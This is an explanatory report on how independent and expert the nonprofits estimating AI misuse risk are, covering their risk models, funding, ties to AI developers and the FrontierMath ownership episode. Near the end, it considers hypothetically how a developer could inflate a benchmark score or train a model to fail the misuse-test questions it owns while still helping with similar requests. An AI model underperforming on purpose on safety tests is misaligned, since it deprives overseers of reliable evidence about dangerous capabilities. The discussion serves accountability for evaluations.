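# How independent and expert are the nonprofits that estimate AI misuse risk?

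## Who estimates AI misuse risk outside the developers, and what independence means

AI misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm people could do by deliberately using AI, for instance to break into computer networks or start an epidemic. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), assess this risk for their own products. The nonprofits RAND, SaferAI, SecureBio, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute also work on it from outside these companies. Their figures matter largely because they don't come from the company selling the model. How useful an outside estimate is depends on how the nonprofit produced it and what ties it has to the developers.

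### What a misuse risk estimate is

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry that definition over to AI. A risk model describes the steps from an AI capability to a harm and attaches a number or a range to each step. For misuse, the simplest version has four factors:

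expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Many risk models in other industries use a single term for how often harmful events begin. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits that term into actors and attempts because AI could affect them separately. AI might lead more people to attack, and it might also let each attacker work faster.

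Here is an invented example. Suppose some criminal groups try to extort money from mid-sized companies by locking up their files.

| | Little or no AI help | With AI help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try it | 200 | 240 | ×1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 | ×2 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | ×1.5 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | ×1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $43.2 million | ×4.32 |

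The $10 million is the baseline, the estimated risk when attackers have little or no help from AI. The uplift is the increase that comes from AI help, here $33.2 million a year. None of the four factors more than doubled, but the total more than quadrupled because the changes multiply. Errors multiply in the same way. If a second group of experts thought that AI would leave the success rate at 2% instead of raising it to 3%, the total with AI would be $28.8 million and the uplift would be $18.8 million, more than two fifths lower.

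In real risk models, experts give a range for each factor, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible damages. The factors may also be correlated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an AI model that is good at creating malware will probably also be good at avoiding detection, and that few risk models handle such links properly. A risk model also covers only the kinds of attack its builders chose to include, which is why participants in the workshop behind that paper thought that many current methods give something closer to a lower bound.

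For the baseline, modellers have incident reports and historical rates. They have much less evidence for estimating the risk with AI help. They can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models, or an uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with and without AI. Neither measures the risk directly. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, since an AI model may contain a great deal of virology knowledge without anyone having the motive, laboratory and patience to use it.

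To estimate harm from scores, modellers mostly rely on expert elicitation, a structured way to collect numerical judgements from experts when data are scarce. A common form is the Delphi study, in which people estimate alone, discuss their answers, and then estimate again.

Nobody can yet check most of these judgements against events. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened. Readers deciding whether to believe an estimate therefore have to look harder than usual at the people who produced it.

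### The five groups

SaferAI publishes estimates of misuse risk as damages, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes them as probabilities. SecureBio, RAND and Epoch AI mostly supply inputs for such estimates.

SaferAI is a small French nonprofit that Siméon Campos founded in 2023. According to the OECD's page on its managing director, Henry Papadatos, it is trying to close the gap between how AI companies and older industries handle risk. Malcolm Murray, a former managing vice president at the research firm Gartner, leads its quantitative work. A grant write-up on Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, described many of the team as junior and listed, among the uses for new money, a salary for the executive director, who had been living on other grants. SaferAI rates developers' risk management and helps to write standards. It also uses the four-factor equation to estimate damage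 in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the expected yearly damage from each. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute grew out of research on superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of predicting events. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for that research. The institute announced its launch in December 2022, with a core team of six and the aim of making forecasting useful for real decisions, including those that depend on unlikely or distant events. It now runs panels of experts and forecasters on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Its main misuse estimate comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams,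 Righetti and colleagues, 2025), for which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test. Each participant gave one probability for the whole chain of events, without having to multiply four factors.

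SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of practical questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Kevin Esvelt, a professor who works on biotechnology and its dangers, co-founded SecureBio because he expected the number of people able to make and release a pandemic pathogen to grow quickly. Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* describes the resulting strategy as "Delay, Detect, Defend". AI is only part of this. SecureBio also runs a programme to detect new outbreaks early, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. For AI, it writes benchmarks and tests models, some before release. It does not usually estimate the probability of an epidemic.

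RAND is much older and larger than the other four. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces created it in 1946 as a project under contract with Douglas Aircraft, to keep the scientists who had worked on the war. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948. RAND's *How We're Funded* gives revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, most of it from US federal agencies. The relevant part of RAND is the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which it formed in November 2025 by merging a technology policy centre with one on biological threats. A job advert, RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, gives its size as about 75 full-time staff. CAST publishes studies of AI security and biosecurity. RAND researchers also devised a scale of attackers that others now use, running from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable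 states.

Epoch AI tracks computing power, chips, data centres and benchmark scores, and it would be a mistake to cite it as chiefly a misuse modeller. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates its founding as an organisation to April 2022 and counts 13 staff, and its current team page lists 23. Its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, tests mathematics. Some of its data are relevant to misuse, such as the data on biological AI models that it collected for the funder Sentinel Bio. But a risk modeller can mostly use Epoch AI's data to see how fast capabilities are improving, and can learn very little from them about how many people would use those capabilities to do harm, or how often they would succeed.

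The groups also borrow from one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% figure depends on a score on SecureBio's test, and SecureBio helped find out whether a real model had reached that score. SaferAI classifies attackers by RAND's scale, and a RAND researcher, Jair Aguirre, co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report. Sharing scales is sensible because incompatible ones would help nobody, but agreement between two groups is weaker evidence than it looks if both figures rest on the same test or the same people.

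### Four kinds of independence

A group can be outside the AI companies, which is often all people mean by "independent", and still have a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an assessor a reason to prefer one result, whether or not the tie changes the result, and such ties take several forms.

Financial independence means that nobody with a stake in the answer pays for the work. The obvious worry is fees, grants or gifts from a frontier developer, its linked foundation, its industry body or its staff. A group can also have a financial stake of its own. Epoch AI's *Funders* discloses that the group keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, on the reasoning that gains would come when its work matters most. Philanthropy isn't neutral either. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mainly by Dustin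 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has long treated advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe. It is by far the largest donor that Epoch AI lists, and it also appears among RAND's donors. A group that depends on donors who think the danger is large has some incentive to find a large danger, the opposite of the incentive that developer money creates.

Access independence concerns what a group can see without a developer's permission. Anyone can test a model that is on public sale, but outsiders need permission to test an unreleased model or one without its safety filters, or to see records of how people have tried to abuse a model. That permission can come with conditions. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that the group was considering testing unreleased models but worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

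Personal independence is about careers and friendships. An assessor who used to work at a developer, hopes to work at one, or has close friends there may find some conclusions more awkward to report. These ties can matter without any funding, so a list of funders will not reveal them.

Intellectual independence means not sharing one outlook with everyone consulted. If a modeller asks nine people who all learned the subject at the same workshops and from the same few papers, nine similar answers are weaker evidence than they appear. A lack of this kind of independence is hard to observe from outside and can arise without anyone behaving badly.

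A group can have one of these kinds of independence without another. SecureBio says in its published principles for assessing models that it asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and does other tests unpaid. It also refuses funding that depends on the result, and keeps control of its methods and published reports. When SecureBio does an unpaid test of a model that is not yet public, it has no financial tie to the developer for that job, but it still needs the developer's consent. Epoch AI, by contrast, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but its public dashboard scores models that are already available, and it needs nobody's consent for most of those.

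### Why expertise and independence can pull apart

There may not be many experts without ties who could make these estimates instead. Judging how much AI helps someone make a virus or attack a power grid requires understanding both the hazard and the AI. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants said that specialists in the hazards were scarce, that specialists who also knew enough about AI were rarer still, and that meaningful estimates needed people with both kinds of knowledge. Murray, Barrett and colleagues had already complained of the same shortage, but SaferAI staff helped write both papers, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

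The epidemic study provides better evidence. Of its 46 experts, 78% had at least one doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. In its summary memo, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. So people who knew the hazard very well were wrong about the AI by at least five years. The generalist forecasters made much the same mistake. The 1.5% estimate could still be right, because it assumes that AI has this capability. But someone who misjudges how quickly models improve may well also misjudge how much a model with a given score could help an attacker.

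The people who know both current AI and a field such as virology or cybersecurity are largely those who have spent a lot of time testing recent models on dangerous tasks. The best places to do that are inside the developers or at organisations that developers give access to. SecureBio knows what models can do in virology partly because developers have given it early access. Omer Nevo, who co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, is at Irregular, a security company that tests models for frontier developers. Such experience makes a person's estimate better informed, but it also creates ties that a sceptical reader would want to know about. These ties don't necessarily make the estimate too low, since some of the harshest critics of AI companies used to work for them. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie would probably leave a panel that understood viruses or networks but was several years behind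 on AI.

There are two ways around the shortage, but neither is very satisfying so far. One is to use superforecasters, who are less likely to have a career in the industry at stake. Jackson and colleagues treat it as an open question whether superforecasters can judge something as technical as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. The other is to use AI models in place of experts, which SaferAI has tried. This is cheap and quick, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular, because the system making the estimate is the same kind as the one being assessed. It also makes the estimates depend on the developers, who train the most capable models for the job.

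## How to trace a group's grants, and what they show

Grants are the easiest tie for an outsider to check, because several funders publish what they gave. The records are scattered and sometimes disagree, so it helps to check them in a fixed order.

### Where to look

A reader should start with the group's own funding page, though these pages vary a lot in detail. Epoch AI gives a date, a purpose and usually an amount for every donation of $70,000 or more. RAND names everyone who supported it with at least $100,000 in a year and gives a total for each type of payer, but doesn't say how much any single donor gave.

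The next step is to find the same grants in the funder's records, which often add the length of the grant and the name of the employee who recommended it. Typical entries are Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*. Open Philanthropy is Coefficient Giving's old name, so searches should cover both names. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, keeps a second set of records, including Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor in this field, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers RAND, SecureBio and SaferAI, as well as four closely related organisations. A figure copied from a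 database should include the date it was copied, because funders sometimes change old entries, as Open Philanthropy did in October 2024 when it revised the amount of a SecureBio grant.

The third source is tax filings. US charities file a yearly public return called Form 990. The public copy usually hides the names of a charity's donors, so the funder's return is more useful than the recipient's. A private foundation has to list every grant it paid and the investments it holds, but it can file its return for one year as late as the following November. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity, are a bigger obstacle. The donor recommends a grant and the charity pays it, but the charity's return does not show who recommended it. Epoch AI labels $1.1 million of its donations as coming from donor-advised funds, including $600,000 from Tallinn. RAND lists one gift from the National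 Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving" and another from the same trust with no recommender.

The best source for who paid for a particular estimate is the study's own acknowledgements or funding statement, because the information above doesn't show this. It may list a sponsor too small to appear on the group's main page, or one that paid a co-author's employer.

Some money will still be untraced, typically small gifts, contract fees and grants whose size nobody has published. The table below lists the main grants to the five groups.

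| Group | Funder | Amount | Date or period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million in nine grants | June 2022 to October 2026 | Mostly general support |
| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | May and October 2026 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | January 2025 | General support |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Technology policy training and a research fund |
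| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $14 million | 2023 | Biosecurity |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $10.5 million | After April 2023 | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $6 million | After July 2024 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | Good Ventures | $2.5 million | May 2025 | Emerging technology programmes |
| RAND | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.02 million | 2025 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
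| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | $10.08 million | February 2025, for three years | General support |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | $1.07 million | Two years | Panel of AI experts |
| SecureBio | Open Philanthropy | $4 million | November 2024, for three years | General support |
| SecureBio | Open Philanthropy | $3.43 million | After August 2023 | Outbreak detection |
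| SecureBio | Open Philanthropy | $1.42 million | Three years | Biosecurity research |
| SecureBio | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $754,000 | 2025 | General support |
| SaferAI | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $311,000 | 2025 | General support |
| SaferAI | Adam Gleave, through Manifund | Most of $125,000 | 2024–25 | General support and hiring |

The 2025 amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund are recommendations, and some of that money depends on other donors giving too.

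### Epoch AI's dependence on one funder

Epoch AI publishes enough detail for a simple calculation. The donations with amounts on its page add up to $50,056,707, and $47,845,707 of that came from Coefficient Giving:

$47,845,707 ÷ $50,056,707 = 95.6%

A single general grant of $22,732,096 from October 2026 makes up nearly half of Coefficient Giving's part. If we leave out everything that Epoch AI dates to October 2026, Coefficient Giving's share is still 93.5%.

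The 96% is Coefficient Giving's share of the donations Epoch AI lists, not of its total income. Epoch AI leaves out gifts under $70,000 and lists a grant from Schmidt Sciences without an amount. It also names its clients, including some frontier developers, but not what they paid. Epoch AI would need $13.7 million more from other sources to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to 75%, or $45.6 million more to bring it down to half. Small gifts are very unlikely to add up to that much. Contract fees could lower the share considerably, but outsiders can't tell how large they are.

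Losing Coefficient Giving would probably force Epoch AI to shrink, but it could lose any one of its other listed donors and carry on much as before. This dependence matters more for choices that are harder to check, such as which trends Epoch AI tracks, than for its benchmark scores, which outsiders can mostly repeat.

### Why RAND's total reveals little about its AI work

RAND looks like the opposite case. Only $2.9 million, or 0.6%, of its $469.7 million in revenue for the 2025 financial year came from the private sector. Foundations gave $32.2 million, and a separate category of contributions came to $59.2 million. No company or philanthropist could threaten RAND as a whole by withdrawing funding.

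But RAND's AI studies come from its AI centre, CAST, and RAND publishes no separate budget for CAST on the funding page. Much of RAND's $469.7 million in yearly revenue is for research on schools, health care and the US Army, so any money for AI looks small beside the total. The $6 million gift to the Technology and Security Policy Center, now part of CAST, equals 1.3% of that revenue, but about $80,000 for each of CAST's 75 or so staff. A company could likewise pay for a sizeable part of one centre while providing only a tiny share of RAND's revenue.

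Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures made all five of the RAND gifts in the table for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The five gifts come to $38.5 million. The total may be higher, because the funder also refers to support in July 2024 that could be the $10.5 million gift or an additional one. Matheny used some of the $38.5 million for a graduate school and a centre for the study of China, so not all of it paid for work on misuse. The $14 million for biosecurity and the $6 million for the technology policy centre are the gifts most clearly relevant here.

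Sources give two figures for the biosecurity gift, $14 million and $16.5 million. A copy of Open Philanthropy's own entry from May 2024 lists $14 million. The funder may have raised the amount later, as it sometimes does, or someone may have added a different gift to it. The $2.5 million difference equals the gift of May 2025, but that one was for emerging technology. Without a dated entry for the larger figure, $14 million is safer to cite.

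### The Forecasting Research Institute, SecureBio and SaferAI

The $10.08 million for the Forecasting Research Institute comes to $3.36 million a year. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave the institute $358,850 for work on "tripwire" tests, meant to show that an AI system has reached a dangerous level of capability, and it has funded several other smaller projects there. To calculate a share like Epoch AI's, a reader would need the institute's total revenue, which US nonprofits report on Form 990.

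It is hard to tell which of SecureBio's grants pay for AI work. Open Philanthropy labels only two small ones as AI projects, $37,000 for improving benchmarks and $18,548 for a dashboard of AI models' biological capabilities. The $3.43 million for outbreak detection has little to do with AI. The general support and the money for biosecurity research could have gone to AI testing or to something else. Coefficient Giving therefore gave somewhere between about $56,000 and $5.5 million to SecureBio's AI work, a range too wide to be very useful. SecureBio also received a grant from a fund that the developers pay into, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

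The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $754,000 for SecureBio. It also recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a project that screens orders of synthetic DNA, and named SecureBio as the charity to receive the money. Adding up payments by receiving charity therefore gives about three times the correct figure for SecureBio's own work.

SaferAI is the least open of the five about its funders. Gleave, who co-founded the AI safety group FAR.AI, recommended a grant to SaferAI through Manifund. According to the grant write-up, SaferAI could not publish a detailed list of its funders. The write-up described them only as several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety world, and added that SaferAI might share more in private. Gleave reported no significant relationship with the team.

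Other organizations' records have since filled in part of the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for SaferAI in 2025, including $111,000 promised only as a match for other donations. That is a large sum for a small group. SaferAI's leaders had told Manifund they would spend their next $300,000 partly on hiring researchers to work on risk models. SaferAI also has a share in a European Union contract. These records are incomplete, so anyone who relies heavily on a SaferAI estimate would do well to take up the offer and ask.

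### What the philanthropists own and whom they know

Philanthropic money can have ties to the developers. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a *New York Times* story about Moskovitz, who was one of Anthropic's first investors and a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The stake was worth billions of dollars by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

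Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, said in a social media post that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic was worth more than $7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and made up the majority of the foundation's portfolio. Readers could check this against Good Ventures' tax return, which lists its investments. If Bass is right, money for groups such as Epoch AI depends partly on Anthropic's share price, which can change quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later.

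Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic too. The Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости (2026), in *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, estimated his assets at €15.5 billion when Anthropic went public. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave more than half of the small amount that Epoch AI received from sources other than Coefficient Giving, so Epoch AI's second source of money has the same kind of tie to Anthropic as its first.

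Open Philanthropy also has family and career ties to AI companies through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it with Moskovitz and Tuna. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. These ties don't show that he influenced any grant in the table, but a grantee that harshly criticised Anthropic would be criticising the company that employs a co-founder of its main funder.

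Bass draws a much stronger conclusion. Writing about METR, another nonprofit that tests AI models, he says an evaluator whose funders own Anthropic stock is "on Anthropic's payroll" and cannot risk hurting the company. He also says these funders pay for alarming publicity because it makes the models look powerful. I find it hard to see what result could count against this theory, since he could explain a reassuring figure as protecting the stock and an alarming one as advertising the product.

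The public behaviour of the people involved also makes it less likely that the funders are simply protecting an investment. Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn went further in a BBC interview reported by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. He wants a halt to AI training, though people could keep using current models. A halt would probably cost both men's causes a lot of money. Nolan also found that prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic before it went public. The financial tie remains, however, and some critics dismiss such warnings as hype or as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead.

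The tie may soon become closer. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the pledged shares at close to $80 billion before the flotation. The pledge is voluntary and the founders can withdraw it. If even a small part went to groups that assess AI risk, it would be far larger than any grant in the table and would plainly count as developer money.

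### Whether one funder's worries set the agenda

Another complaint is about the funders' beliefs. A funder can shape the evidence without influencing any results, by choosing which questions researchers can afford to study. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $10.08 million partly for forecasts of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The institute will therefore naturally publish more about rare catastrophes than about everyday fraud. Its epidemic estimate could still be sound, but the number of studies about catastrophe isn't evidence that catastrophe is likely.

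This complaint reached the US Congress in December 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to work with RAND. Members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration", according to the news story *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They also expected NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money.

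The passages the story quotes from the letter are about scientific standards. The criticism of Open Philanthropy came from people who spoke to the reporter, including an anonymous AI policy professional who asked how RAND could take the funder's money and then government money for the same work. A reworded copy of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), adds second-hand evidence of what the committee thought, reporting that two such people said lawmakers and committee staff were worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and the growing attention to existential risk.

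NIST replied that it had made no decisions, was exploring a competitive process and kept its scientific independence. RAND generally says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias whoever pays, but an outsider can't verify that from a funding page. A better defence is that the terms of the gifts let Matheny decide how to spend them, so the funder did not commission particular findings. But Open Philanthropy said it made its April 2023 gift partly because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it, and a funder that chooses to fund a leader whose priorities it shares has little need to give him instructions.

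The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round offers rare evidence on how much a funder's outlook matters, because three panels of evaluators could consider many of the same applications. The main panel recommended $754,000 for SecureBio and nothing for SaferAI. The panel focused on freedom recommended $307,000 for SaferAI and nothing for SecureBio. The panel focused on fairness recommended $4,000 for SaferAI and nothing for SecureBio or RAND. People who advise the same donor can therefore disagree sharply, which counts against the idea that they all share one view. A small group's budget could also change easily with a different choice of evaluators. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each of them and could adjust the final amounts.

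### Public money as a counterweight

Governments can reduce this dependence, and two of the smaller groups now have government work. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats under the EU's AI Act. The three-year contract went to a consortium that FAR.AI leads and that also includes SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio had already won an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute that NIST was setting up in 2023.

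The EU contract gives SecureBio and SaferAI a funder that holds no Anthropic shares, and their consortium had to win a tender to get it. The contract does much less to make them intellectually independent. Four of the consortium's six members, FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, were also on Tallinn's list in 2025. SecureBio will supply the Commission with existing tests, including the VCT, which the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic estimate already depends on.

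Governments have their own interests too. About 71% of RAND's revenue in 2025 came from US federal agencies, much of it from the military and other security bodies, which have reasons to care more about some threats than others. Work for governments can also be harder to check. Epoch AI, for example, prefers projects it can publish but makes exceptions when advising governments on sensitive subjects.

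## How to find out what developers pay for and control

Developers mostly pay nonprofits through private contracts, so their money is harder to trace than a philanthropist's grants. The terms of these contracts matter more than the sum. A developer that pays $50,000 and can withhold the results has more control over what the public learns than one that pays $5 million without that right.

### Forms of developer money and what to ask about them

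Developer money can reach a nonprofit in five main ways. A nonprofit can also own shares in AI companies, which gives it a stake in their success even if they pay it nothing.

| Tie | What it could influence |
|---|---|
| Paid assessment of a model | Which version the nonprofit tests, how long it gets, and whether the developer hires it again |
| Commissioned benchmark | What the test covers, who owns the questions, and who sees them in advance |
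| Grant from a linked foundation | Which of the nonprofit's projects grow, and how freely it criticises the developer while hoping for renewal |
| Pooled industry fund | Which topics researchers across the field can afford to study |
| Gifts from a developer's staff | How willing the nonprofit is to upset its donors' employer |
| AI shares the nonprofit owns | Whether it gains when AI companies do well |

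The same questions are worth asking about each payment:

- Who chose the topic? A developer can get an honest but reassuring report by paying for a test of something its model handles well.
- Who owns the data? The owner may be able to stop other researchers from checking the result.
- Who sees drafts? A developer can catch mistakes in a draft, but it can also ask for softer wording.
- Who can delay publication? A warning is much less useful once the model is on sale.
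- Does the nonprofit hope for more work? If so, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whatever the contract says.

Some details of what a developer pays for and controls may be in the nonprofit's client list, a study's funding statement or the developer's system card, which describes its tests of a new model. If they aren't, a reader can ask the nonprofit for the terms of its agreement with the developer. If the nonprofit isn't allowed to discuss those terms, the reader learns that someone else controls part of what it says.

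Evaluators can have good reasons to take payment from developers. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. If developers paid nothing, charitable donors would cover part of the safety costs of some very rich companies.

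A nonprofit that refuses developers' money may still not fully control what it publishes. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. But METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, but a reader who checked only its funding would miss them.

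### How OpenAI came to own most of FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics, not misuse risk, but OpenAI could have made the same arrangement for a test of virology or hacking.

Epoch AI paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath with money from Nat Friedman, a technology investor, and approached several possible funders for the full benchmark. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, describes the terms it then agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI provided money and technical expertise, and it commissioned and owns 300 advanced problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

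Neither side has published the contract's price. One rough outside estimate, based on Epoch AI's job adverts, is that building the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Even $2 million would be only about 4% of the donations Epoch AI lists, so a check for large funders could easily have missed the contract.

The contract also stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI gave it only ahead of its own announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024. OpenAI said in that announcement that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI acknowledged the funding in one sentence of a footnote to its updated paper. Epoch AI didn't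 yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had promised to keep their work secret, and most apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use it. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and had told others nothing. The contract only partly explains this, because Epoch AI later said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Some contributors might have refused to help a developer test its models if they had known they were doing so.

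OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Even if OpenAI kept that agreement, it could have raised its score another way. A developer can run many trial versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that does best. Suppose that 20 versions each have a 25% chance of solving any given problem, and that luck affects each version separately. The best of the 20 would then score about 30% on 300 problems, though it is no better at mathematics than the others. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but an outsider couldn't rule it out.

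The usual protection is a holdout set, a group of problems that the developer can't see. Besiroglu said that one existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer believed o3's score but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before using the holdout set. Epoch AI then said it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

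A set of 50 is small. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the standard error of its score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

and the score would usually land anywhere between about 13% and 37%. Such a set could expose a result that was mostly the product of leaked answers. It could not reliably detect the five-point gain in the example above.

The criticism in January 2025 was harsh. Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain the business arrangement and how far it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part,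 and to publish such agreements without being asked.

Epoch AI now lists its clients by year. OpenAI's later contracts, both from 2026, were to audit FrontierMath's data and to work on checking answers to a newer set of open problems. Google DeepMind has commissioned a joint report, model evaluations in 2025, and a 2026 test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. xAI commissioned model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic commissioned a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Having several competing clients makes Epoch AI less dependent on any one of them. But the list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000, and it doesn't show who owns the data or reviews drafts for each contract. OpenAI also owns FrontierMath's core problems and could see them in advance, while Google DeepMind couldn't unless OpenAI gave permission, which makes it harder to compare the two companies' scores fairly.

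A developer wants a high score on a mathematics benchmark but may prefer a low one on a misuse benchmark, which tests for dangerous knowledge. If it has the questions, it can train a model to refuse or fail those particular questions, and the model may still help with similar requests that aren't on the test. A low score on a misuse benchmark is therefore much less reassuring if the developer owns the questions.

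### SecureBio's paid assessments and the OpenAI Foundation's grant

SecureBio's AI team assesses models for misuse risk. The head of SecureBio's outbreak-detection division has said that developers typically pay for these assessments, and that OpenAI paid for the assessment of GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release, and OpenAI switched off the model's biological content filters for the test. Eight days is a short time to look for ways around a model's safeguards, and SecureBio said that it had not systematically tested whether users could break them.

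The published assessment doesn't say who paid. SecureBio has since adopted written rules that commit it to disclosing this in every public report, and that let developers see drafts but not remove unfavourable findings. Its web summary of the next OpenAI assessment, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, doesn't mention payment either, so a reader would have to check the full report.

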